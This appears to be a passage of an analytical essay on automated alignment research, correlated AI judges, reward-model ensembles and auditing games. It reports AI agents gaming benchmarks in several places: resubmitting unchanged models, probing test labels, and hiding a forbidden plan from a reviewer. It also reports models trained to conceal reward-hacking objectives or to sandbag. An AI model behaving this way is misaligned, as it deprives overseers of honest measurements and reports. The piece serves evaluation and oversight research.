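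Some scorers follow fixed rules, such as comparing the answer with a key, while others are language models that grade free-form answers or whole transcripts. When a benchmark's original grader was too slow to run, the researchers could replace it with a stronger model after checking that it reproduced the original grades. A replacement chosen this way also reproduces any bias in those grades.

The open-ended conversations were run with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An auditor model receives a description of a failure, invents a situation that might provoke it, and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

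Claude models therefore surveyed the literature, proposed the methods, approved the code, ran the audits and graded them. Models from one family can make the same mistakes, so Sonnet might approve of the same habits that Opus would. The ban on training with Claude's answers keeps the small model from learning the judge's style directly. The small model could still learn it indirectly, because Opus wrote the templates and filtering rules that determined which of the small model's answers to keep.

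But a preference peculiar to Claude cannot explain all the gains. The methods improved results on Petri and also on the benchmarks with fixed rules and answer keys that no Claude model wrote. Petri's situations were new, and the target models came from other developers. For the ten failures as a whole, the evidence of real improvement is fairly strong, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

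Claude models also checked the agents' transcripts for cheating. Sonnet 5 read them in parts, and Opus 4.8 reviewed what Sonnet flagged. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. In its account of the study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that later models may not.

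### Petri as a check

Nobody chose methods by their Petri results, so the audits can show how much a higher benchmark score reflects better behavior. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the agents' ranking, using 100 conversations per method. Lower ratings are better.

| Model | Petri rating for deception | Petri rating for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
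| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method at the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked method for deception had a positive benchmark score, but it was significantly more deceptive than the untrained model in the audit. Higher benchmark scores went with much better audit results up to the median method, but with little further improvement above it. For prompt injection, the median method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement over the untrained model. For deception, the winner was no better than the median method.

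One would expect this if the last part of the search mostly exploited errors in the benchmarks. The researchers also suggest that the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in 30 minutes of training, or that returns may have diminished steadily without stopping. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish these explanations.

Another experiment shows that Petri's ratings could diverge from the optimised score. The researchers reran the search for sycophancy but allowed only methods that a model judged sufficiently surprising. The best of these scored higher on the benchmarks than the original winner but did worse in the Petri audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. A developer with only the benchmarks would have picked the method with the worse Petri rating.

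### Petri as the target

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to self-improvement. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on a general index, so the experiment tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger successor. Sonnet could write training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours, and the best set used about 2,400 examples.

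The headline result is the same score that guided Sonnet, a Petri audit of all ten failures. The best version closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

| Experiment | Score that guided the agents | Score reported as evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | Three to five benchmarks for each failure | A held-out benchmark, then Petri |
| Early version of Opus 4.8 | Petri | Petri |

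The second experiment shows that Sonnet could improve a Petri score on a large model. It gives much weaker evidence that the model became safer in ways Petri does not measure. Choosing the highest of more than 50 scores also favours versions that scored well by chance. Among 50 equally good versions, the highest score would average about 2.2 standard errors above its true value. Repeating the audit would remove this effect of chance, but not any bias in the auditor or the judge.

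The comparison with the released model has the same weakness, because Sonnet selected its data by the Petri score, whereas Anthropic's production training presumably had many other aims. Anthropic describes Sonnet's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure. But it acknowledges that the study covered a narrower set of failures than arise in production, so the two procedures did different jobs. A fairer comparison would use tests that guided neither procedure.

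#### Ten ratings with one bias

Two longer runs on open models show what can go wrong when Petri is the target. Twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, and another twelve trained Qwen2.5-72B. The judge rated the same conversations for ten kinds of harm. A method's score was the share of the ten ratings that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the gaps closed on those ratings. A score of 20 could mean that all ten improved by about a fifth of the possible amount.

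On the 32B model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best method that passed their checks scored 21.6, and every method that scored between the two also failed the check on refusals.

| Kind of harm | Gap closed by the best accepted method | Gap closed by the rejected method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful assistance | 9.4% | 43.2% |
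| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The rejected method did better on nine of the ten ratings. All ten came from one judge and one set of hostile conversations, in which refusing is usually rewarded, so they agreed partly because they shared a bias. Without a measure of refusals, the result would have looked like broad confirmation that the rejected method was safer. Ten ratings of harm can overstate progress toward a model that is both safe and helpful, just as one can.

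The check on refusals was imperfect because the same judge rated them in the same conversations, which presumably contained few ordinary requests. The search also pushed methods up to the limit. The accepted method passed by no measurable margin, and the winner on the 72B model cleared its limit by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When a search tries hundreds of methods against a fixed limit, some will pass by luck.

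In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the researchers rejected methods that increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. These precautions addressed two biases the researchers had foreseen, but a separate held-out evaluation might also have revealed an unforeseen bias.

### The earlier study of weak supervision

Some of the safeguards answer problems from an earlier experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem resembles the one people would face in supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

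PGR = (student − weak teacher)/(ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the weak teacher were 60% accurate and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean an accuracy of 70%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days (800 hours of combined work) for about $18,000.

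The agents did not have the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues therefore call the test set essentially a validation set. Agents tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. They also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours.

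Other shortcuts would have worked even if the agents had never received a test score. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On programming problems, they grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and learned which groups were usually right. These shortcuts also worked on a second test that the researchers had prepared for each subject, with different problems, such as questions from a mathematics competition.

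That second test was meant to show whether a method worked on a different kind of problem. Although the questions differed, the most common answer was usually correct in both sets, so a method that relied on this pattern passed both tests without learning anything about weak supervision. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to patch the environment.

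The researchers did the main search on chat preferences, where such shortcuts were harder to find, and kept mathematics and programming to test the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline for programming. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. The researchers could adjust the settings for each new subject but not the method. These results are better evidence than the original 0.97 because the agents developed both methods on chat data and so could not build in tricks for the other two subjects.

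A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. The method tested gave an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 on the chat data, not the one that reached 0.97. They also suspect that their way of obtaining the model's judgements was too simple. The result is a reason not to assume that a gain on small models will transfer, but it is weak evidence about whether the best method would have worked.

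The later study hid the held-out scores from the agents and had them optimise several benchmarks. Both changes addressed real weaknesses, but neither would have caught the most-common-answer trick if all the benchmarks had contained the same pattern.

### Evaluators that change during the search

In these studies, people chose the evaluators before the search began. But agents may learn to exploit a fixed evaluator, or become too good for it to tell them apart. Iacob and colleagues therefore let the search adopt new evaluators if the new ones do better on a fixed set of labelled examples, called the anchor.

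If the anchor is wrong, the result depends on how it is wrong. Suppose it contains 1,000 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 800 of them. The labellers liked long answers, so they wrongly marked the longer answer as better in 120 of the other 200 pairs. Evaluator A always picks the better answer, and evaluator B always picks the longer one.

| | Truly correct | Agrees with the anchor |
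|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 1,000 | 880 |
| Evaluator B | 800 | 920 |

B replaces A, although A never makes a mistake. The difference of 40 is almost three standard errors, so even a cautious rule would probably allow the replacement. From then on, the agents compete under an evaluator that scores only length. A could be restored only if someone corrected the labels.

If the labellers had made only 80 mistakes, however, A would have agreed with 920 labels and B with 880, so A would have kept its place. The anchor picks the wrong evaluator here only when the labellers get more than half of the short-answer pairs wrong.

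Missing cases are harder to notice than wrong labels. If the anchor contained only the 800 pairs in which the longer answer was better, A and B would both score 100%, so the search could adopt either. A search that tests many evaluators also reuses the anchor's examples adaptively, so its designers would need fresh examples from time to time.

### When nobody has a good test

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that wrong labels and missing cases are a greater danger in research that has no agreed benchmark. As Chen and colleagues summarise the paper, automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors pass undetected. Such tasks include finding ways to oversee systems more capable than people and working out what a model knows but does not say.

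The danger is greater if the undetected errors are systematic. Suppose a developer decides whether a model is safe by averaging ten automated studies, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one model did all ten studies, it is 0.74. The ten studies then give less information than two independent ones, and a developer who assumed independence would report a margin of error less than half the correct size. Human reviewers could correct this if they noticed the shared mistake, but the argument concerns mistakes they would miss.

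Chen and colleagues reply that the failures in their study are easier, because benchmarks for them already exist. The first version of their paper says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The current version says only that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance decide this, in place of open-ended human judgement. The current title also drops the word "reliably" from the claim that automated researchers can mitigate alignment failures, and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

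The agents' success with known failures is good evidence for the narrower claim that this part of alignment research can be automated, but weak evidence about problems that nobody knows how to measure. People still chose the benchmarks, inspected the labels and wrote the instructions for Petri before the search began, and they could have made mistakes. But they could make those decisions once and publish them, and other researchers can now test the same methods on their own benchmarks. Making and checking those decisions is far easier than judging whether 1,601 research ideas are sound.

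The researchers agree that the results may not extend to open-ended research, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures also have no benchmark, because they are rare or new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. One remedy the researchers suggest is a system that automatically builds an evaluation from a few transcripts of a new failure. If Claude models also ran that system, they would propose the fix, write the test and grade the answers, and people would contribute little more than the transcripts.

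## Making a check more independent, and testing whether it is

A developer whose judges all come from one model family can add judges from other families and average their scores. Averaging reduces errors peculiar to one judge, but it helps less when the judges share more of their errors.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Suppose each of J judges has an error with variance s², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of the summed errors consists of J terms of s², one for each judge, and J(J − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

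Var(average error) = s²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J.

For independent judges this would be s²/J. The panel is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent judges, its effective size:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)r).

Nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 count as only 9/(1 + 8r) = 1.8 independent judges. Twenty count as 1.9, and adding more can't raise the count above 1/r = 2. This is because averaging reduces the error specific to each judge but not the error they share, which has variance rs², where s² is the variance of a single judge's error.

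*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above about 2.6.

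The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently, even allowing for some items being harder. On 319 items all nine judges gave the same answer, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, the expected figure would have been about 0.02%.

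Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their votes more independent. Pairs from the same family had only slightly higher correlations than other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

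People did better. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison favours people, though, because the correct answer was defined by a human majority, so a mistake that most people make would not count as one.

On another set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. A developer couldn't have identified the best judge without an answer key, so a panel is still a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust. Kohli notes that earlier reports of gains from panels had compared them with the average judge.

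More sophisticated voting rules help a little. The stable rules that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kuai and colleagues raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a majority vote by giving less weight to judges whose failures resembled those of the other judges or of the model under evaluation. They needed questions with known answers to estimate this resemblance.

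### What disagreement can reveal

Developers often treat disagreement within a panel as a warning. In the same model, the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's average is

D = s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J.

If a panel of nine judges has s² = 1 and r = 0.9, D is 0.09 and the panel's average error has a variance of 0.91. If a second panel of nine has the same s² but r = 0.1, D is 0.80 and the variance is 0.20. The judges on the second panel disagree nine times as much, yet their average is far more accurate. D contains only the judges' individual errors, because subtracting the panel's average from each score removes whatever the judges have in common.

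Disagreement between judges still helps identify those individual errors. Kohli's majority verdict was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items but only 63.1% of the others, so a developer who sent split verdicts to a person would catch many mistakes. The 29 unanimous wrong verdicts would still go unchecked. This is a serious weakness in an optimisation loop, because a search for high scores will favour answers that every judge overrates.

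Afrin and Shihab's limit on how much a search through K candidates can inflate a score, √(2v log K), also applies to panels of judges, with v equal to s²/J_eff. With s² = 1 and 100 candidates, the limit is 3.03 for one judge, 2.26 for nine judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 2.15 for an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation. Searching 10,000 candidates raises the unlimited panel's limit to 3.03, the same as for one judge with 100 candidates, so a larger search can cancel the panel's entire benefit.

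They tested panels of real reward models on school mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers written by a small language model. They tried all 31 panels that five reward models can form. On 120 test problems, averaging the scores of all five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it overstated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores picked measurably better answers than the plain average.

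Even so, the five-judge average found a correct answer to only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. The comparison is imprecise because the small model was right in only 3% of its attempts, and results on one weak model may not extend to stronger ones.

### Ensembles of reward models

Panels can also supply the score used in training. In a reward-model ensemble, several reward models score each answer and the training algorithm uses their average or median. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with models that are small by current standards. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each language model.

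The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but their scores differed on answers selected to score highly on one of them. Scores differed more between reward models built on different base models, and ensembles of those models worked better. In one test, ensembles and single reward models each scored several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the top-scoring summary with one from the original system. The top-scoring summary won 90% of the time when the ensemble's five reward models were built on separately trained base models, 87.3% when the five shared a base model, and 85.3% on average for a single reward model.

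The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues suspected it might share their errors. They repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more cases in which heavier optimisation made the answers worse. The first evaluator had overrated the optimised models, as one would expect of a held-out check that shares the metric's bias.

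No ensemble prevented the faults that all its members rewarded. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward models instead scored factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error.

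Later work has mostly varied how ensembles are built. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that attach several scoring parts to one base model, average the parameters of several reward models, or send each answer to specialised parts of a single network. Some of these need less compute to run, but ensembles with a common base model helped less in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. However, they had to measure errors against another reward model, and mistakes in that reference look like errors common to the whole panel.

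### Anchors that work differently

Adding one independent measure to a panel of judges can help more than adding another similar judge. Suppose nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent votes. A tenth similar judge would raise this to 1.82. A measure that is no more accurate than a single judge, but whose errors are independent of the panel's, would raise it to 2.8 if the developer weighted the two sources by their accuracy. Such a measure can serve as an anchor, and the best candidates work by a different mechanism from the judges.

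An exact checker compares an answer with a key or runs a program, so a confident tone can't influence it, but its rule can still contain the judges' preference. One checker in Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* tested whether an agent had found the right passage in a contract. It divided the number of words shared by the agent's and reviewer's quotations by the number appearing in either, and required at least 0.5. If the reviewer had marked 40 words and the agent quoted only the 15 that mattered, the agent would score 15/40 = 0.375 and fail. Wahi reports that the checker rejected correct quotations because they left out standard wording. A judge that favours long answers would make the same mistake.

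Exact arithmetic can also hide a fault elsewhere. In an early prototype of Wahi's, an optimiser was meant to bring a model judge's ratings closer to those of human experts. It replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder, the judge stopped producing ratings, and the program filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's own ratings had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

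Real outcomes, such as whether a customer contacts the company again, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer's style. But a confident wrong answer may persuade a customer to give up, and users' on-the-spot ratings can reward flattery, as they probably did with GPT-4o. Outcomes also take time and have many causes, so an improvement may be due more to the season than to the assistant.

Experts who did not design the metric can notice what its designers overlooked. A contract lawyer who has never seen the judge's instructions will grade an answer on whether it is right about the contract. The lawyer may still share professional habits with the people who wrote those instructions, such as the belief that careful answers are long. An expert who has already seen the judge's verdict provides a weaker check, because that verdict may influence the expert's own.

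### Measuring shared error with two anchors

With one anchor, a developer can subtract the anchor's score from the metric's and treat the difference as the metric's error. This goes wrong because the anchor has errors too. Keep M = Q + E_M for the metric and H = Q + E_H for the benchmark, and write the anchor as A₁ = Q + N₁, where N₁ is its error. Then

M − A₁ = E_M − N₁ and H − A₁ = E_H − N₁.

Both differences contain N₁, so they are correlated even if the metric and the benchmark share no error. If the anchor's errors are independent of those of the metric and the benchmark, the covariance of the two differences is Cov(E_M, E_H) + Var(N₁).

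Afrin and Shihab remove this contamination with a second anchor, A₂ = Q + N₂. Measuring the metric against the first anchor and the benchmark against the second gives

Cov(M − A₁, H − A₂) = Cov(E_M, E_H) − Cov(E_M, N₂) − Cov(N₁, E_H) + Cov(N₁, N₂).

If the last three terms are zero, only the shared error remains. This is rs² from the Gaussian model, which we can't determine from the two sets of scores alone.

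If the true shared error is 0.5 and each anchor has an error variance of 1, using one anchor would give an estimate of 1.5, three times the true value, while using two would give 0.5. The anchors can be as noisy as the judges, provided the developer has enough answers to average over.

The result holds only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. If the two anchors' errors have a covariance of 0.3 with each other, the estimate rises to 0.8. If both anchors fully share the judges' preference for length, the subtractions cancel it and the estimate is zero, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the benchmark was independent. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. The customer-service company might use a lawyer's check of each answer against the contract and a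 record of whether the customer had to ask again.

Afrin and Shihab confirmed the method only in simulations whose errors met the condition. On the school mathematics problems, they used an exact answer key and a held-out reward model as anchors to calculate a guaranteed limit on the inflation. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate was only 0.017, so the limit was valid but too loose to be useful. They calculate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs. A developer could get a rough estimate, without a guarantee, from far fewer pairs, but would have to rely on argument to establish that the anchors are independent.

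### Planting a known bias

A developer who suspects a particular bias can test for it more directly. A tester who changes an answer without changing its quality already knows that the difference in quality is zero. A planted-bias test for length would work as follows:

1. Choose a feature that should not affect the score, and write down in advance how each measure ought to respond.
2. Draw a random sample of real answers and make a longer version of each by restating its points, adding no facts.
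3. Have people who know the subject, but not the purpose of the test, confirm that the two versions are equally useful. Discard the pairs that fail.
4. Make a third version of the same length as the original with one important fact wrong.
5. Have the metric, the benchmark's graders and the anchor score all the versions separately, in random order.
6. Compare each measure's average change with its margin of error.

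The wrong fact shows whether a measure responds to quality at all. Without it, a broken scorer that gave every answer 3 out of 5 would pass the test for length.

In an invented example, the customer-service company tests 200 answers and adds 100 words to each. The table gives the average change in each measure, in standard deviations of that measure's scores on the original answers. The margin of error is about 0.1.

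| Measure | 100 extra words, same content | One wrong fact, same length |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge (in-loop metric) | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Graders (held-out benchmark) | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Lawyer's check against the contract (anchor) | +0.02 | −0.90 |

The judge and the graders both give padded answers higher scores, and padding raises the judge's score by more than a serious mistake lowers it. If tuning had made the assistant's answers 200 words longer and the effect grew in proportion to length, length alone would have raised the benchmark by about 0.5, so most of a reported gain of 0.6 would not reflect better answers.

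If the graders' results had moved by only 0.02, the company could have ruled out a large shared preference for this kind of padding. If the lawyer's results had also moved by 0.25, the company would have needed to examine the pairs again, because either the lawyer shared the preference or the extra words were useful.

Fein and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they tested reward models with and without the phrase "I'm not entirely sure." Afrin and Shihab also cite evaluator stress tests by Akter, Shihab and Sharma, which change answers in controlled ways to separate the effect of exploitable features on the evaluator from the effect of better content.

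Such a test covers only the biases that somebody thought of. Its result also depends on how the tester plants them, since a model under training may learn to lengthen answers in subtler ways than restating each point. Some features are also hard to change alone. For example, making an answer sound more confident strengthens its claim, and the stronger claim may be less accurate.

Wahi's canary cases are test cases within the benchmark that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence that the agent has found a way round the test. They detect cheating rather than a shared preference, but they also let a developer recognise a misleading score without knowing the system's true ability.

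### Auditing games

An auditing game applies the same idea to the people or programs that look for faults. The organisers give a model a fault and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and to avoid revealing that objective. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, a researcher said that building the model was difficult and took several months.

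Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them had access to its weights and a sample of its training data. According to DeepMind's account, several teams identified the objective and the specific biases, relying heavily on the training data, and the team without the data failed. One failure is weak evidence of how much the data matters, but the result is a concern for outside auditors, who often can't see how a developer trained its model.

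The organisers could score the auditors because they knew the model's actual objective. When auditors examine an ordinary model and report nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or their methods are poor. In the game, a team that found nothing had definitely failed. The organisers could also judge whether a team had found the actual objective or only a plausible story about the model.

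A fair auditing game needs some models with no hidden fault, because an auditor that always finds something will score well if every model has one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which a model auditor read 50 answers from another model and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. One of the models was an ordinary version of Llama with no quirk. When the questions asked about quirks directly, the auditor correctly reported none only 8% of the time. It usually described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could fit almost any model. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time.

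*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team trained five models for auditors to examine. Two models sandbagged, meaning they scored below their real ability on a test, and three were benign. To mislead the auditors, the team could also give the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A referee required each sandbagging model to score at least 10 points higher on some test when it received a password, which proved that it was hiding an ability, and allowed each benign model to lose no more than 5 points.

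After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. The organisers then let them train the models, and after another 80 hours they had two right. Guessing would have done about as well or better. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the game showed that methods that had mostly worked on simpler models in a trial game could fail against an opponent trying to defeat them.

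People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that human auditors vary in skill and that experts are hard to recruit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems by using an AI auditor, which starts afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many opening passages for the target to continue.

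These rates are generous because the auditor could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. They also depend on how the organisers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it gave much smaller improvements on models that had learned from example conversations. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

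The newest games audit research projects rather than models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a neutral third team chose the research questions and settled the rules, and the auditors examined each project without knowing whether the researcher had sabotaged it.

### Benchmarks written by an opponent

Taylor and colleagues' game is also the nearest example of opposed authorship, because the team that wanted the auditors to fail chose the tests as well as training the models. A developer could do something similar for an ordinary benchmark by having the questions written by a competitor, a consumer group, or testers who earn a bonus for each confirmed failure. People who expect the assistant to be long-winded will look for questions on which a long answer does harm, the kind that the developer's own staff are least likely to think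 of.

An opponent has its own bias and may write trick questions or mark a good answer wrong on a technicality. A neutral referee should therefore confirm each answer before the question counts, just as the referee in the sandbagging game policed both teams.

If the two sides err in opposite directions, the true gain can fall between their benchmark results. In the Gaussian example with a true gain of 1.77, a friendly benchmark (r = 0.5) would show 2.66 and an opposed one (r = −0.5) would show 0.89. A developer with both results could reasonably report that range for the gain.

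But parties with opposed interests can still err in the same direction. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes because they had the same gaps in their knowledge, and two rival companies could both believe that a thorough answer is a good one. In that case both benchmarks would overestimate the gain, and the interval between their estimates wouldn't contain it.

Another safeguard is to fix the benchmark before anyone chooses the metric. The people writing the benchmark then can't know the metric, though they may still share its bias, and nobody can discard questions because their results conflict with the metric's. The developer should record the questions, answer key and scoring rule at the start, since any of them could otherwise be changed later to suit the metric. However, a developer who knows the benchmark may choose a metric that agrees with it.

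### Cost, expertise and comparability

Independent checks take more work than model judges. The sandbagging game took 240 hours of auditing for five models, on top of the time needed to build them. Model verdicts can reduce the number of trusted labels a developer needs. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when the judge is no more capable than the system under evaluation, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce that number by more than half. In that case, a company that needed 1,000 verdicts from lawyers would still need at least 500.

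Wahi faced this problem with a benchmark of code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 of its 54 code directories. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to score the other 39. He acknowledges that the rest of his paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark. This may be a defensible choice for a small team, as long as readers know which scores came from the engineers and which came from the model.

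Excluding the people who designed the metric can also exclude those who know the subject best. The Gaussian model offers some guidance on when this is worth doing. Suppose the metric's errors have a variance of 1, and insiders would build a benchmark whose errors have a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 with the metric's errors. Suppose outsiders would build one with a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.1. When the true gain is 1.77, the insiders' benchmark shows an average gain of 2.78 and the outsiders' shows 2.02. The outsiders' benchmark is closer to the true gain on average, although any single result from it is less reliable. Insiders can still contribute facts, such as the terms of a contract, while others write the questions and grade the answers.

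A new benchmark also interrupts the record of past scores, because a developer can't compare this year's score on the new test with last year's on the old one, as the rebuilt ImageNet tests showed. Running several older versions of the system on the new benchmark restores part of the record, but it doesn't help a reader compare two companies that were each tested on a benchmark written by their own opponents. It's usually better to keep one common test for comparison and add an independent one to check it, though this costs more than replacing the common test.

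### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge most of these trade-offs if they know who made the check. A developer can usually provide this information with very little effort, even when it lacks the resources for a better benchmark. The table shows what the customer-service company might have to disclose, with invented details where the example gives none.

| Fact to disclose | The company's answer |
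|---|---|
| Who chose the benchmark, and when | The team that tuned the assistant, after it had chosen the model judge |
| Which alternatives it rejected, and why | One other benchmark, because it agreed less well with the judge |
| Who wrote the questions and answer keys | Four employees who had read many answers that the judge rated highly |
| Who or what graded the answers | Paid graders, whose instructions the tuning team wrote |
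| Links between the graders and the judge | The judge's developer trained it on preferences from people who followed similar instructions |
| Which labels came from people and which from models | All from people |
| What each party did not know | The graders did not know which assistant wrote each answer, but the analyst did |
| How often the team had used the benchmark before | Never |
| Which anchors and planted biases it tried | No anchor, and one test for length, in which the judge and the graders both preferred padded answers |
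| Who paid for the check, and who gains from a good result | The company, in both cases |
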